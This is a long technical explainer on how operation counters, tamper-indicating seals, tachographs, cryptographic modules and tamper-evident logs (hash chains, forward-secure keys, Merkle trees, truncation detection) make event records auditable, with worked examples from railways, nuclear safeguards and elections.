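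High-voltage circuit breakers, the large switches that cut off current in a power grid, often have a counter that maintenance staff use to judge wear. In many designs the breaker's linkage drives the counter, so the count rises only if the mechanism moves. Comparing the count with the control room's list of commands therefore tests the equipment rather than the staff. If the list has twelve commands to open and the counter shows eleven openings, the breaker probably failed to open once.

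Some counters measure the effect of an action directly. Under the instructions for a fluid dispensing system, in a copy from manualedistruzioni.it, an attendant who suspects that an order came up short compares the last totalizer reading in the log book with the current one. The calculation is the same as at a railway station, but the totalizer measures how much fluid left the tank, regardless of how much was ordered.

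### Miscounts, tests and replacements

A worn contact can send two pulses for one operation, which makes a complete register look as if it is missing an entry. A weak pulse can fail to move the wheel, which can hide an operation that nobody registered. An auditor should find out how often each fault happens before accusing anyone. Suppose, for illustration, that a counter double-counts once in 1,000 operations and staff forget to make an entry once in 50. A surplus count is then about 20 times more likely to come from a forgotten entry than from the counter. A railway can measure its own rates by comparing counters with registers across many stations.

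Technicians also advance the counter when they test the emergency button after a repair. Each test needs its own entry, but someone could record another operation as a test to avoid explaining it. For a real test, the signal department's maintenance records should show a technician at the station at that time.

Tests are still worth the paperwork because a counter with a broken coil or a loose wire stays at the same number, just like a working counter at a station with no emergencies. A test that moves it from 0421 to 0422 shows that it was working on that date. Designers can also wire the circuit so that the override works only while current flows through the counter's coil. Cutting the wire then disables the button, which removes the motive for cutting it, but a failed coil can also leave staff without an override when they need one.

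When a counter is replaced, someone must record the old counter's final reading and the new counter's starting reading. If the old counter was removed at 0421 and the new one started at 0007, the auditor needs both numbers to add up the operations on each. Without them, there is no record of how many operations took place between the last inspection and the replacement. An operator who wants to hide operations might report a fault and ask for a new counter. This is much harder to do if both serial numbers are recorded, two departments sign for the exchange and the old unit is kept.

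Without replacing the counter, the remaining way to lower its reading is to advance it past its maximum until it wraps around to the lower number. Turning 0421 into 0420 on a four-digit counter takes 9,999 more pulses. If each pulse requires a full emergency release with its two-minute wait, this takes almost 14 days without a break. Somebody who can attach a pulse generator to the coil's wires, with 40 milliseconds on and 40 off, needs about 13 minutes. A six-digit counter raises that to about 22 hours but requires two more wheels.

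The wiring therefore needs as much protection as the counter's face. Indian Railways requires control panels to have covers that staff can lock and seal. Keutguda's relay room has two independent locks. The station master holds one key and the signal maintainer holds the other, so neither should be able to work alone on the circuits inside.

### A counter beside a data logger

The Indian manual also requires a data logger at every relay interlocking. A logger can store the time of each operation and the state of the surrounding signals, which makes it a better source than the counter for reconstructing a particular emergency and makes the counter look redundant.

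Anyone can read a sealed counter through its window or photograph it, while reading a logger takes software. The counter keeps its number through a power failure, and its memory cannot fill up and overwrite last month's operations. Counters are cheap enough for a station to fit a separate one for every kind of override.

The counter is most useful when the logger's record has a gap. Suppose a logger has no data from 01:00 to 05:00, and the shift readings show that the emergency counter advanced by three during the night shift. If the surviving log contains one emergency operation from that shift, the other two probably took place during the gap, and an auditor can ask the station master about them. The comparison works only if the counter has its own connection to the control circuit. Some stations now have computer screens in place of panels, and if the count on the screen comes from the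 same software as the log, one fault can remove an operation from both.

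## Seals and enclosures that show physical tampering

A counter without a reset knob is reliable only if nobody tampers with its wheels or wiring, so operators and inspectors put seals on the cases, covers and cable connections of recording devices. *New Research on Tamper-Indicating Seals* (Johnston, 2006) summarizes 15 years of work on such seals by the Vulnerability Assessment Team at Los Alamos National Laboratory.

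### What an inspector compares

A seal needs an identity that is hard to copy and a part that changes permanently when someone removes it. Someone must also record the seal's appearance at installation, and an inspector must compare the seal with that record to detect tampering.

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries do not divert nuclear material from peaceful use, has used the same basic metal seal since the 1960s. The IAEA's *Small device big effect* describes the seal as a copper and brass device no larger than a coin. An inspector passes a wire around the item and through the seal, then snaps a cap onto the base. On a later visit, an inspector checks the wire and the container for damage, cuts the wire and takes the seal back to headquarters.

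IAEA staff compare random scratches and smears of solder on the inside of the seal's cap with images from before the seal went into use, according to the agency's *Safeguards Techniques and Equipment*, a handbook from about 2011. Random scratches are much harder to reproduce than a serial number.

The handbook treats the container, the wire and the seal as one system and calls for examining all three. An intact seal on a recorder's lid does not show whether someone has tampered with the back panel or the hole where the cables enter. For some nuclear containers, the IAEA also scans the closing weld with a laser and compares the scan with an earlier one.

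Verifying passive seals takes time. The IAEA verified more than 17,000 of them in 2021, and when a seal has to go to headquarters, inspectors must wait for the result. The agency is gradually introducing a new passive seal that it says an inspector can verify on site with a handheld device.

If a seal fails the check, inspectors no longer know what has happened to the uranium and have to measure it again. An auditor who finds a broken seal on an event recorder cannot measure a past brake command again, and the recorder may hold the only trace of it.

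### A seal that keeps its own log

A passive seal such as the metal cap has no power supply. It can show that somebody opened the container since the last inspection, but not when, how often or for how long. An electronic seal monitors the closure continuously and logs each opening and closing.

The IAEA's electronic optical sealing system (EOSS) uses a loop of optical fiber in place of the wire. The seal sends a pulse of light around the loop about every 125 milliseconds. If the light stops coming back, the loop is open, and the seal records the date, time and duration of the opening. The loop can be more than a kilometer long. The IAEA wrote that it knew of no way to splice the fiber between two pulses.

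Small switches monitor the enclosure around the seal's electronics, and a foil of fine wires lines the inside of the housing to detect drilling. When the seal detects an intrusion, it erases its encryption and authentication keys, which makes it permanently unusable. An emergency battery that lasts about ten years powers this response. The main batteries last two years and sit in an outer compartment, so staff can change them without opening the electronics.

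An inspector reads the log by connecting a dedicated reader. The seal uses its keys to check that a command comes from an authorized user and to encrypt its replies. A seal without its keys cannot give a valid reply, so the inspector learns that something is wrong, although a failed circuit might look similar.

Inspectors can also read the seal remotely and link it to surveillance cameras. The IAEA lets plant operators attach or detach these seals, and inspectors then compare the logged openings with the activities the operator declared. Suppose the log shows a nine-minute opening on the morning of March 3 and another opening at 02:40 on March 9. If the operator declared maintenance only for the morning of March 3, the second opening is unexplained. The log also doesn't show what anybody did during the nine minutes of the first opening, though a camera might.

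The Active Universal Asymmetric Seal is now replacing EOSS. In August 2025, the IAEA reported the newer seal at eight facilities in four countries. "Asymmetric" presumably refers to public-key cryptography, which lets someone check a message without holding the key that signed it. According to the same report, the agency's electronic seals, cameras and other monitoring systems had an availability above 99.9 percent. That figure counts equipment failures, so it doesn't measure how often tampering goes unnoticed.

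### The truck tachograph

Tachographs record how far and how fast trucks and buses travel, and how long their drivers work and rest. A haulier can make money by keeping a driver on the road past the legal limit, and the driver is alone with the device all day.

EU Regulation 165/2014 (consolidated text, EUR-Lex, 2024) distinguishes the vehicle unit in the cab from the motion sensor and its cables. The unit contains the memory, the clock, a printer and slots for the drivers' smart cards. The sensor sits at the gearbox and measures the vehicle's movement. Someone could tamper with its connection outside the cab, so the regulation requires a seal between the sensor and the gearbox and on any other vulnerable connection.

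An approved workshop also pairs the sensor with the unit electronically. The two then exchange encrypted messages, so the unit can reject signals from a different sensor. But encryption protects a measurement only after the sensor has made it.

Since June 2019, new vehicles have therefore carried a "smart" tachograph that uses a satellite navigation receiver as a second source of motion data. It compares the two sources and records a "vehicle motion conflict" if they disagree, so anyone cheating now has to falsify both consistently. A conflict can also have an innocent cause, such as a ferry crossing, when the truck moves but its gearbox doesn't turn.

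The current version, required in new vehicles since August 21, 2023, can also check that the satellite signal is genuine. CORTE, ETF, IRU and SQUARIS's *TRACE 2 Enforcement Guidance Document on Regulation (EU) No 165/2014* (2023), written for the European Commission, notes that Europe's Galileo satellites would not offer this authentication service in time. Early units went into trucks without the feature and need a workshop visit to add it. Since July 1, 2026, vans over 2.5 tonnes in international transport have also needed the current version.

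The unit records events that may point to tampering. The Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC) lists faults, tampering attempts, calibrations and each time someone, such as the police, reads the data. Police at the roadside can receive part of this record by radio from a passing truck. The transmission includes motion conflicts, sensor faults, the number of power interruptions in the past ten days, the latest clock adjustment and the start of the latest attempted security breach. The guidance describes the transmission as a way to choose which trucks to stop, and any suspicion still needs a proper inspection.

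An officer who suspects manipulation may break a seal to look behind it. The officer must keep an official control card in the tachograph from that moment until the inspection ends, and must issue a written statement. Both the tachograph's records and the statement then show later inspectors who broke the seal.

The driver's card stores at least 56 days of activity, according to the European Commission's *Tachograph*, and the vehicle unit stores about 12 months, according to the JRC. Having two copies makes it harder to lose or selectively delete a period, but does not protect against a false motion signal, which both copies would contain.

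### How often inspectors find manipulation

The European Commission doubted the older seals well before the smart tachograph. Its *Impact Assessment on measures enhancing the effectiveness and efficiency of the tachograph* (2011), for which it consulted the JRC, states in a heading that seals "do not properly perform as an indicator of tachograph manipulation". Smart tachographs now need seals certified by an independent laboratory. Until February 28, 2022, workshops could still fit seals that the manufacturers had certified themselves.

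Estimates of how often tachographs are manipulated vary widely. ROADPOL's *Manipulating Tachographs On the Rise* (2021), from a network of European traffic police forces, reports 321 cases among 206,304 trucks checked in October 2020, or about one truck in 640. According to trans.info's *Authorities in Netherlands calculate annual losses caused by tachograph manipulation*, the Dutch transport inspectorate finds manipulation in 5 to 30 percent of inspections, which even at the low end is about 30 times the ROADPOL rate.

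Dutch inspectors may have picked trucks that already looked suspicious, and they probably searched harder than officers in a mass campaign. Bert van Voorthuizen, one of the inspectors, gives another reason for the wide range. The share of checks that catch cheating climbs toward 30 percent when inspectors discover the latest technique, then falls when cheats switch to a new one. A low rate can therefore mean that drivers are honest or that inspectors haven't yet discovered the latest technique.

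The same uncertainty affects ROADPOL's claim that tampering rose between October 2020 and February 2021, when police checked 240,924 trucks. More cases could mean more fraud or better checks. The number of detected cases does not show the true rate of tampering, and this also applies to recorders on trains and ships.

### Enclosures that erase their keys

Like the EOSS, some other devices destroy their own keys when somebody opens them. The US government standard FIPS 140-3, published as NIST's *Security Requirements for Cryptographic Modules* (2019), grades such protection. It covers cryptographic modules, the components that hold secret keys and use them to encrypt or sign data. An event recorder might use one to sign its entries. The detailed requirements come from an international standard, ISO/IEC 19790, whose current, third edition is ISO/IEC's *Information security, cybersecurity and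 privacy protection* (2025).

atsec's *FIPS 140-3 overview* (2019) sets out the physical requirements for the lower levels, and AMD's *Physical Security*, a chipmaker's guide, covers the upper two.

| Level | Main physical requirements | What this adds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Production-grade components | No special evidence of opening |
| 2 | Tamper evidence and an opaque covering | A trace for an inspector to find later |
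| 3 | Strong enclosure or coating, with detection and response on covers and doors; any tamper-evident seals uniquely numbered or otherwise identifiable | Erasure of unprotected secrets when somebody opens a cover or door |
| 4 | Detection and response over the whole enclosure, and protection against induced faults | The same erasure wherever somebody breaks in |

The difference between levels 2 and 3 matters most to an auditor. A torn label is useful only when someone looks at it, and by then an intruder could have been signing false entries with a stolen key for months. A level 3 module prevents this by detecting the intrusion and erasing the key at once, provided its sensors work and have power. Level 4 protects against intrusions that bypass the covers and doors. According to AMD, levels 3 and 4 also guard against someone forcing the module to run outside its normal conditions.

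If the module erases its key when someone breaks in, and the recorder encrypted its entries with that key, the evidence is lost too unless someone else holds a copy of the key. It is safer to sign entries with one key, which the module can erase, and encrypt them with another that an outside party also holds.

A certificate for the module does not cover the recorder around it. Even a level 4 module would have signed the false position signal at Bahanaga Bazar. According to Entrust's *What Is FIPS 140-3?*, validations under the previous standard, FIPS 140-2, moved to a historical list on September 21, 2026, so it also matters which standard the certificate is under.

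### What happened when researchers tested seals

*Vulnerability assessment of passive tamper-indicating seals* describes a Los Alamos team's attempts to open 79 kinds of passive seal without leaving a trace that an inspector would find. Some of the seals were in use or under consideration for nuclear security and radioactive waste. The team defeated all 79 with quick, low-tech methods, and a seal's price was a poor predictor of its security.

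Los Alamos National Laboratory (1997) later announced that Johnston and three colleagues had made 132 successful entries on 94 different seals, defeating every seal they had studied. The seals ranged from cheap adhesive tape to expensive optical and electronic devices. The two samples probably overlap.

These results show that skilled people could defeat each design. They do not measure how likely tampering with a seal in service is to escape notice, because an intruder at a guarded plant may have less time, less practice and only one attempt. Still, since all of these many designs were defeated, there is little reason to assume that any ordinary seal is safe. Johnston (2006), in *Some Comments on Choosing Seals & on PSA Label Seals*, concludes that every seal can be defeated and that no single seal is best for every use. The choice depends on the likely adversary, the staff and their training,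 among other things. He also warns that manufacturers, vendors and users typically overestimate how hard their seals are to defeat, which is a reason to treat the IAEA's confidence in its fiber loop with some caution.

In *Seals on NJ voting machines, 2004-2008*, Princeton computer scientist Andrew Appel describes visiting his New Jersey polling place, where plastic straps sealed the cartridges that held the votes. Poll workers were supposed to write each strap's serial number in an official report. Appel's colleague Ed Felten later obtained dozens of these reports through an open-records request, and about half the time the workers had forgotten to record the number. Without it, an inspector cannot tell the original strap from a replacement.

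Inspection was weak too. Princeton CITP's *Unpeeling the mystique of tamper-indicating seals* quotes Avi Rubin, another computer security researcher, who had asked to handle the tamper-evident tape used in an election. After practice, he believed he could tell peeled tape from untouched tape, but only if he concentrated hard, and he did not see the election judges taking that much care.

In *Security Seals on Voting Machines*, his full study of New Jersey, Appel concludes that seals, as typically made and used, are usually easy to defeat, and that their effectiveness depends on the protocol for applying and inspecting them. He wants that protocol to be public for elections. In *Why seals can't secure elections*, Appel (2011) argues that witnesses from the parties and the public must be able to train in spotting tampering with the particular seals in use. He doubts that this is practical and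 knew of nobody who had tried it.

An outside auditor of an event recorder similarly needs to know how its seals are inspected. If the operator keeps the method secret, the auditor has to take the operator's word that a seal passed.

### Better inspections and more than one seal

The Los Alamos study of 79 seals also found that minor, inexpensive changes could greatly improve many of them. The IAEA has an independent body look for weaknesses in every seal it authorizes. Its staff compare seals with reference images that the plant operator does not control, whereas New Jersey's poll workers often had no reference to use.

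The IAEA also uses about 2,000 fiber-optic seals called COBRA each year, typically together with metal caps. Closing a COBRA seal cuts some of the fibers in its cable at random, so light shone through the cable makes a unique pattern. An inspector photographs the pattern and checks it against the photograph on the next visit. An intruder who could copy the scratches in a metal cap would still have to reproduce this pattern.

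A rough calculation suggests where improvements would help most. Suppose tampering leaves a visible trace 90 percent of the time, a reference record exists half the time, as in New Jersey, and an inspector who has the record notices half of the traces. The first and last figures are invented. The chance of detecting the tampering is then 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.5, or about 23 percent.

Improving the inspection routine for a single seal helps far more than adding a second, different seal with the same figures. Suppose one logbook holds the reference for both seals. When the entry exists, each seal has a 0.45 chance of exposing the intruder, so the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.55², or about 70 percent. But the entry is missing half the time, which lowers the overall chance to 35 percent. With a single seal, a reference record 95 percent of the time, and an inspector who notices 90 percent of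 traces, the chance is 0.9 × 0.95 × 0.9, or about 77 percent.

A better routine has no advantage against an intruder as skilled as the Los Alamos team, who may leave no visible trace. A second seal of a different kind is more useful in that case, because the intruder needs a second set of skills and more time at the site. It helps most if the two checks have as little in common as possible. At the IAEA, an inspector examines the COBRA seal on site and headquarters examines the metal cap, so one careless examination does not compromise both checks. A railway with thousands of sealed cases could not afford that everywhere, but its technicians could photograph each seal as they attach it and send the picture to another department.

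## How cryptography exposes changes to a log

A seal on a recorder's case does not show whether someone has changed the stored entries through a maintenance port or a network connection. Cryptography lets an auditor check the entries themselves by adding short values to the log that an attacker would have to change along with the entry. How hard that is depends mostly on who else holds a copy of those values and which secret keys are still in the recorder when the attacker gains access.

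### A chain of digests

A cryptographic hash function, written H, turns a message of any length into a short number called a digest. The widely used SHA-256 produces 256-bit digests. The same message always gives the same digest, a small change to the message gives a very different one, and nobody knows a practical way to find two messages with the same SHA-256 digest.

In a hash chain, the recorder computes each digest from the new entry and the digest before it:

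*h*ᵢ = H(*h*ᵢ₋₁ || *m*ᵢ)

Here *m*ᵢ is entry number *i*, *h*ᵢ is its digest, and the two bars mean joining the previous digest and the new entry into one message. Each digest therefore depends on its own entry and every earlier one.

Suppose a recorder logs a stop command at 14:02, a valve closing at 14:09 and a pump stopping at 14:15, but the operator wants the log to show that the valve closed at 14:03. Real digests are too long to work out by hand, so this example uses a toy function that multiplies the previous digest by 7, adds the time as a four-digit number, and keeps the last three digits. Starting from 0, the first digest is 402. The second is 223, the last three digits of 7 × 402 + 1409 = 4223.

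| Entry | True time | Digest in the log | Altered time | Digest after the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop command | 14:02 | 402 | 14:02 | 402 |
| Valve closed | 14:09 | 223 | 14:03 | 217 |
| Pump stopped | 14:15 | 976 | 14:15 | 934 |

If the operator changes only the time, an auditor who recomputes the second digest gets 217 but finds 223 in the log. If the operator also replaces 223 with 217, the mismatch moves to the third entry, where the auditor gets 934 and finds 976. The operator can replace that number too, and then everything matches. A computer can do the same to a real log of thousands of entries almost instantly, because the hash function is public and requires no secret. The patent *Event auditing system* notes that in a scheme that chains files by their hashes, an attacker who also rewrites the linked files can escape detection.

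The chain becomes useful once somebody outside the operator's control holds one of its digests. If an inspector recorded the third digest as 976 on the last visit and it is now 934, the inspector can tell that the log was changed. The recorded digest is an external anchor, like the counter reading an inspector takes away from a railway station, but it covers the content of every entry up to that point as well as the number of entries. It doesn't cover later entries, so the operator can rewrite up to 24 hours of entries with one anchor a day, or up to 60 seconds with one a minute.

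*Black Block Recorder* (White, Caiazza and colleagues, 2019) describes a recorder for robots built around such anchors. The design addresses the risk that a robot and its manufacturer could together shorten or alter the record after an accident. The log stays private, but the recorder publishes checkpoints, each consisting of a digest and its position in the log, to a shared ledger whose validators check each submission. Each chain starts from a random number, because otherwise two logs with similar first entries could show the same digests, and an outsider could guess a likely entry and test the guess. A railway could get much of the same protection by emailing a digest to its regulator every hour.

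### Keys that the recorder erases

Anchors require a network connection or a visitor. To protect entries made between anchors, a recorder can use a message authentication code (MAC), a short tag computed from the entry and a secret key. Nobody without the key can compute a valid tag for an altered entry. But the recorder needs the key to make the tags, so an intruder who takes over the recorder also gets the key and can alter any of these entries and compute valid new tags for them.

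The solution is to use each key once and then erase it. The recorder tags entry *i* with key *K*ᵢ, computes the next key and deletes the old one:

*K*ᵢ₊₁ = H(*K*ᵢ)

Each key is the hash of the previous one, and the hash function is easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse. An intruder who breaks in after the third entry finds *K*₄ in memory. The intruder can compute *K*₅ and every later key from *K*₄, but not *K*₃, and so cannot tag a false version of the third entry. The auditor keeps a copy of *K*₁ somewhere safe, derives all the other keys from it and checks every tag.

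In the late 1990s, Schneier and Kelsey's *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines* described a method that needs little computation to protect log entries made before an attacker captures the machine. The attacker cannot read those entries, and cannot change or destroy them without being detected. Kelsey later wrote in an email, quoted in Travis H.'s *Interesting bit of a quote* (2006), that at least two other people had apparently come up independently with the idea of deriving each key from the previous one.

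Forward integrity means that if an attacker takes over the recorder, an auditor can still detect any alteration of the entries made before the takeover. The attacker can still destroy those entries, and can write false ones from then on, because the current key produces valid tags for them. For example, an attacker who takes over at 14:20 can log a shutdown at 14:25 that never happened, and the entry will have a valid tag.

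The tags don't show when an attacker took over the recorder. To decide how much of the log to trust, an auditor needs other evidence, such as an electronic seal that recorded an opening at 14:20. The cutoff is easier to find if the recorder erases its keys when someone opens the case, because valid tags should stop at that point.

Forward integrity works well against an intruder who gains access late. It is much weaker against an operator who has had the recorder from the start, because anyone who copied *K*₁ at installation can rewrite the entire log. The auditor or another outside party should therefore supply the first key and put it in a module that the operator cannot read. Even then, the operator can feed the recorder false signals. Kelsey cautions in the email that such logs work only if the logging machine is trustworthy when it writes them.

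Erasing a key is also difficult because flash memory often writes a new value to a different location and leaves the old one in place for a while. The designer has to make sure that no readable copy remains.

An auditor who holds *K*₁ could forge entries too, and an operator facing a large claim for damages might accuse the auditor of doing so. *Logcrypt* (Holt and Seamons, 2005) addresses this with public-key cryptography. The recorder signs with a private key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key, which cannot be used to sign. An operator, a regulator and a court can then all check the same log without trusting one another with a secret.

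### Checking one entry without the whole log

An auditor checks a hash chain against an anchor by recomputing the chain, which requires every entry in the stretch being checked. The operator of a large plant may have millions of entries and good commercial reasons not to share them all. A Merkle tree lets the operator prove facts about a few entries without revealing the rest.

The recorder hashes each entry to get a digest, then hashes neighboring digests together in pairs, and repeats the pairing until one digest, the root, remains. In a log of eight entries, *h*₁₂ is the digest that covers entries 1 and 2. To prove that entry 3 is in the log, the operator supplies the entry and the digests *h*₄, *h*₁₂ and *h*₅₆₇₈. The auditor hashes entry 3, then hashes the result with *h*₄ to get *h*₃₄, hashes that with *h*₁₂ to get *h*₁₂₃₄, and hashes that with *h*₅₆₇₈ to get the root. If this matches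 a root that the auditor already holds, entry 3 was in the log.

An inclusion proof, which shows that an entry is in the log, grows by one digest each time the log doubles in size. For a log of 1,048,576 (2²⁰) entries, the proof needs 20 digests, or 640 bytes at 32 bytes each.

A consistency proof shows that the operator has only added entries since an earlier date. Suppose an auditor holds the root from when the log had six entries, which the recorder made by combining *h*₁₂₃₄ and *h*₅₆. The log now has eight entries, and the operator supplies *h*₁₂₃₄, *h*₅₆ and *h*₇₈. The auditor recomputes the old root from the first two digests, then computes the new root by combining *h*₅₆ with *h*₇₈ and combining *h*₁₂₃₄ with the result. An operator who had changed any of the first six entries could not find three digests that produce both roots. For a log of about a million entries, this proof also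 takes about 20 digests.

In 2009 Crosby and Wallach published a tree of this kind for tamper-evident logs. RFC 9162 is an experimental internet specification from 2021 for public logs of website certificates. According to *Evidence Coverage for Intent-Bound Execution* (Wu and Zhang, 2026), it defines both kinds of proof. Under the same specification, the log issues a signed receipt that promises to include an entry within a maximum delay. Such receipts would also be useful for control commands, because a dispatcher who kept the receipt for a stop command could later prove that the log should contain that command.

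White and colleagues point out that adding a checkpoint to a tree takes slowly increasing work as the log grows, while adding one to a plain chain always takes the same amount. They chose a chain because a robot has limited computing power and the auditor's computers have plenty. For a recorder that logs a few emergency stops a week, either method needs little computing power, so the choice depends on whether outsiders will need to check single entries.

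Neither structure stops an operator from keeping two logs and showing the regulator one root and the insurer another. Both would receive valid proofs for the log they were shown. They would discover the difference as soon as they compared roots, so it helps to send every root to at least two parties who check theirs against each other's.

### Cutting off the end of a log

Deleting the end of the log, called truncation, is often the easiest way to hide a recent event. If someone deletes the toy log's third entry, the first two still have the digests 402 and 223, and the chain still passes verification. Erasing keys doesn't expose the deletion by itself, because the tags on the remaining entries are still valid.

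*Rethinking Tamper-Evident Logging* (Zhao, Shoaib and colleagues, 2025) shows how an earlier system, KennyLoggings, failed in this way. KennyLoggings stored its tags unencrypted next to the entries, so an intruder could delete the latest entries and restore an older tag that matched the remaining entries. The paper's system, Nitro, keeps one running tag in memory that combines the tags of all entries so far.

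In a simplified example with two-digit tags, three entries have the tags 52, 17 and 80, and the recorder keeps only the last two digits of their sum. The running total goes from 52 to 69 to 49. To hide the deletion of the third entry, an intruder has to change 49 back to 69 by subtracting 80. But the recorder never stored the 80, and nobody can compute it without the third key, which the recorder has erased. A guess at a two-digit tag has a 1 in 100 chance of being right. Nitro's tags have 64 bits, which lowers the chance to about 1 in 18 quintillion.

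A single running tag would show that the log had changed, but not where. Nitro therefore saves the tag from time to time, encrypted so that an intruder can't restore an old one. If the saved tags match through entry 4,000 but fail at entry 5,000, the auditor can still rely on the first 4,000 entries.

This protection fails if the attacker restores an earlier copy of the recorder's entire memory. Restoring Monday's copy on Friday returns the keys, the entries and the running tag to a state that was valid on Monday. A hardware monotonic counter exposes the restoration. The recorder has to advance this counter for every entry, and the chip that holds it has no command for lowering it. If the restored log ends at entry 418 and the counter is at 421, three entries are missing. An operator may try to replace the chip, but a chip with its own signing key makes a replacement easy to recognize.

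An external anchor also exposes truncation if it includes the number of entries. An inspector who holds the digest of entry 418 will notice if the log ends at 410, but not if entries 419 to 421 have been removed.

Some designs end a log with a closing entry, which the recorder writes at an orderly shutdown before it erases its last key. A log without one was either truncated or interrupted. Accidents often cut the power, so the closing entry is most likely to be missing when an investigator needs the log. A backup supply that runs the recorder for about a second removes much of the ambiguity between truncation and interruption. Until the log closes, heartbeat records at fixed intervals can make a premature end easier to notice.

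### The interval between an event and its protection

An entry is unprotected until the recorder has tagged it or moved it out of an attacker's reach. Computers that log many events usually collect entries in memory and send them in batches, because sending each one separately is slow. *HARDLOG* (Ahmad, Lee and Peinado, 2022) notes that existing systems often waited tens of seconds between batches, while an attacker needs only a few hundred milliseconds to tamper with the log. It also cites a report that investigators found signs of log tampering in 72 percent of the attacks they examined.

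HardLog puts the log in a separate device attached to the computer. The device only appends entries, using an internal index that always increases, and it accepts deletion commands only from an administrator over an authenticated connection. An intruder with full control of the computer can't change what the device has already stored.

The researchers divided events into two groups. Eleven kinds of system call, such as starting a program or changing permissions, count as critical, and the computer has to send their entries to the device before it carries them out. Another 33 kinds, such as reading a file, go ahead at once, and their entries follow shortly afterward. The longest delay for these is

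*d* = 2*t* + *c*

where *t* is the time needed to send a full buffer and *c* is a small constant for freeing up the processor and other resources. The factor of 2 covers an entry that arrives just after a transfer has started, because it has to wait for that transfer to finish before its own can begin.

To test this limit, they ran 12 threads that generated entries as fast as possible and repeated the test 1,000 times for each buffer size. The longest delay was under 15 milliseconds with a 1 MB buffer and 83 milliseconds with a 10 MB buffer.

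The prototype, made from a hobbyist circuit board and an ordinary solid-state drive, cost $120 and connected by USB to a desktop computer running Linux. Across eight common programs, it slowed the computer by a geometric mean of 6.3 percent, compared with 9.5 percent for Linux's standard audit software, which gives the log no such protection. The slowdown varied widely between programs, and Redis, a database that makes a great many small reads and writes, ran 48 percent slower.

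A recorder of control commands handles far fewer events than Redis, so its slowdown should be negligible. What happens when the recorder fails matters more to a plant. HardLog pauses any program that tries to do something loggable while the buffer or the device is full. That is sensible on an office computer, but on a safety controller it could delay an emergency stop. A stop command should therefore run immediately and be logged a few milliseconds later. Requiring the log entry first makes more sense for commands that remove a protection, such as an override or a restart, because delaying them usually leaves the equipment in its safer state. The override button that works only while current flows through its counter follows the same principle.

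Ahmad and colleagues assume that attackers come in over the network and have no physical access to the device. A plant operator who wants to hide a late shutdown does have that access, so a device of this kind would also need the seals and enclosures that protect other recorders.

Nitro needs no extra hardware. It tags each entry immediately in the operating system's kernel and replaces the key before an attacker can use the logged event to gain control. The entry can then wait in ordinary memory, because the tag would reveal any later change. This works only if an attack always takes longer than computing one tag. To keep up with a busy machine, Nitro gives each processor core its own key and running tag, so no core has to wait for another.

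Zhao and colleagues tested Nitro on virtual machines with 36 logical cores, running seven demanding workloads 30 times each. It added 10 to 25 times less overhead than QuickLog2, the best earlier tamper-evident system they knew of. Both systems dropped log entries when they could not keep up. Nitro lost 0 to 2.17 percent, depending on the workload, and QuickLog2 lost 31 to 98 percent. In separate tests, the researchers altered logs from two known attacks, and Nitro detected the change every time and correctly identified the intact entries.

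Losing 2 percent of entries matters little to an investigator tracing an intruder through thousands of file operations, but it is serious if a lost entry is the only record of a shutdown. A dropped entry could also be mistaken for a deleted one, because if Nitro tags an entry and then drops it, the running tag would presumably break in the same way. A control recorder should rarely be busy enough to lose this many entries, though an attacker might flood it on purpose.

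The two sets of results don't show which system is faster, because Zhao and colleagues measured extra processor time on a server and left HardLog out of their tests due to the hardware it needs. Nitro can show that someone changed or deleted entries, but of the two, only HardLog can prevent an intruder from wiping the disk. Zhao and colleagues suggest combining the two methods, which seems right for a recorder that may hold the only trace of a command. The tags would reveal changes made to an entry in the milliseconds before it reaches the device, and the device would then prevent its deletion.

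In industrial equipment, most of the unprotected interval may come before the recorder receives a reading. If a valve controller reports the valve's position once a second, a change can go unreported for almost a second before the recorder can tag it. Someone with access to the controller or the cable can falsify the reading in that time. Moving the cryptography closer to the sensor shortens the interval, as the encrypted link between a truck's motion sensor and its tachograph does.

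### Which entries should exist

All these methods protect only the entries that the recorder has made. If a recorder never received a signal, its log can be intact and still leave out the event. An entry may also be missing because the step it would describe never took place. An auditor needs a list of the entries that should exist to tell these cases apart.

Wu, Zhang and two colleagues explain what a list of expected records requires. Someone has to specify in advance which action and which attempt the check covers, which equipment and stages it includes, what record each stage should produce, and who should supply that record and by when. Whoever runs the check must also identify themselves and state the time of the check, since records can arrive late.

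The paper's main example is a command to disable an account that a program uses to log in to a service. If the system refuses the command, four records are due: the request, the exact command, the decision and the refusal. If the command goes ahead, seven are due, and the last is the service's own report of the final result. That report is due by minute 30 but arrives at minute 40. The paper gives no units, so minutes are used here only for illustration.

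A check at minute 31 returns "incomplete" and lists the missing report. An existing status report from minute 12 can't take the place of the final result because it records only that the outcome is unknown. A second check at minute 41 returns "complete within scope". The missed deadline stays on record even though the late report has a creation time of minute 25, because that time doesn't show when the auditor received the report.

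The third possible result is "unknown". An auditor who finds no final report in a file from the operator can't conclude that none exists, since the operator may have handed over only part of the log. The auditor can call the account incomplete only if they know the search covered every place where the record could be. Concluding that the command went no further also takes positive evidence, such as the record of a refusal, because a missing later record doesn't prove it.

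The same distinction applies to repeated attempts. In another of their examples, the records of one attempt are complete, but nobody knows how many attempts there were, so the result for all attempts together is "unknown". A sealed counter that advances with every attempt could supply the total.

For the train in Wyoming, a list of this kind might have included the engineer's emergency command, an acknowledgement from the device on the last car, a drop in air pressure at the rear and a fall in speed. The log would then have been incomplete after the first item, however well a hash chain protected it. If the railway had listed only the engineer's command, the same log would have counted as complete. Wu and Zhang accept that a poor list can produce this result. The operator therefore shouldn't be the only one to write the list, and nobody should be able to shorten it after an accident. A complete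 set of records can still contain false information, such as the recorded position of the points at Bahanaga Bazar.

Wu and Zhang tested their method only on examples they constructed, in which they assumed that the auditor knew every event that should have produced a record. In a real plant, identifying those events is likely to be the hardest part of the work, and it depends more on the wiring and on independent counts and measurements than on cryptography.

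## Time stamps, ordering and gaps

An auditor who uses a list of expected records has to rely on the clocks that stamped the entries, because the list sets a deadline for each record. A hash chain can reveal that a time stamp was changed after it was recorded, but not that it was wrong to begin with. Recorders at the same site often have separate clocks, which can disagree by more than the interval the auditor wants to measure.

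### Why a time stamp is approximate

Clock offset is the difference between a recorder's clock and a reference, usually Coordinated Universal Time (UTC), at a given moment. Drift is the change in that offset over time. An inexpensive quartz clock commonly gains or loses about 20 parts per million, or 1.7 seconds a day and 52 seconds in 30 days.

Resolution is the smallest time difference that the recorder can store. If the recorder stores only whole seconds, events at 12:00:03.1 and 12:00:03.9 can get the same stamp.

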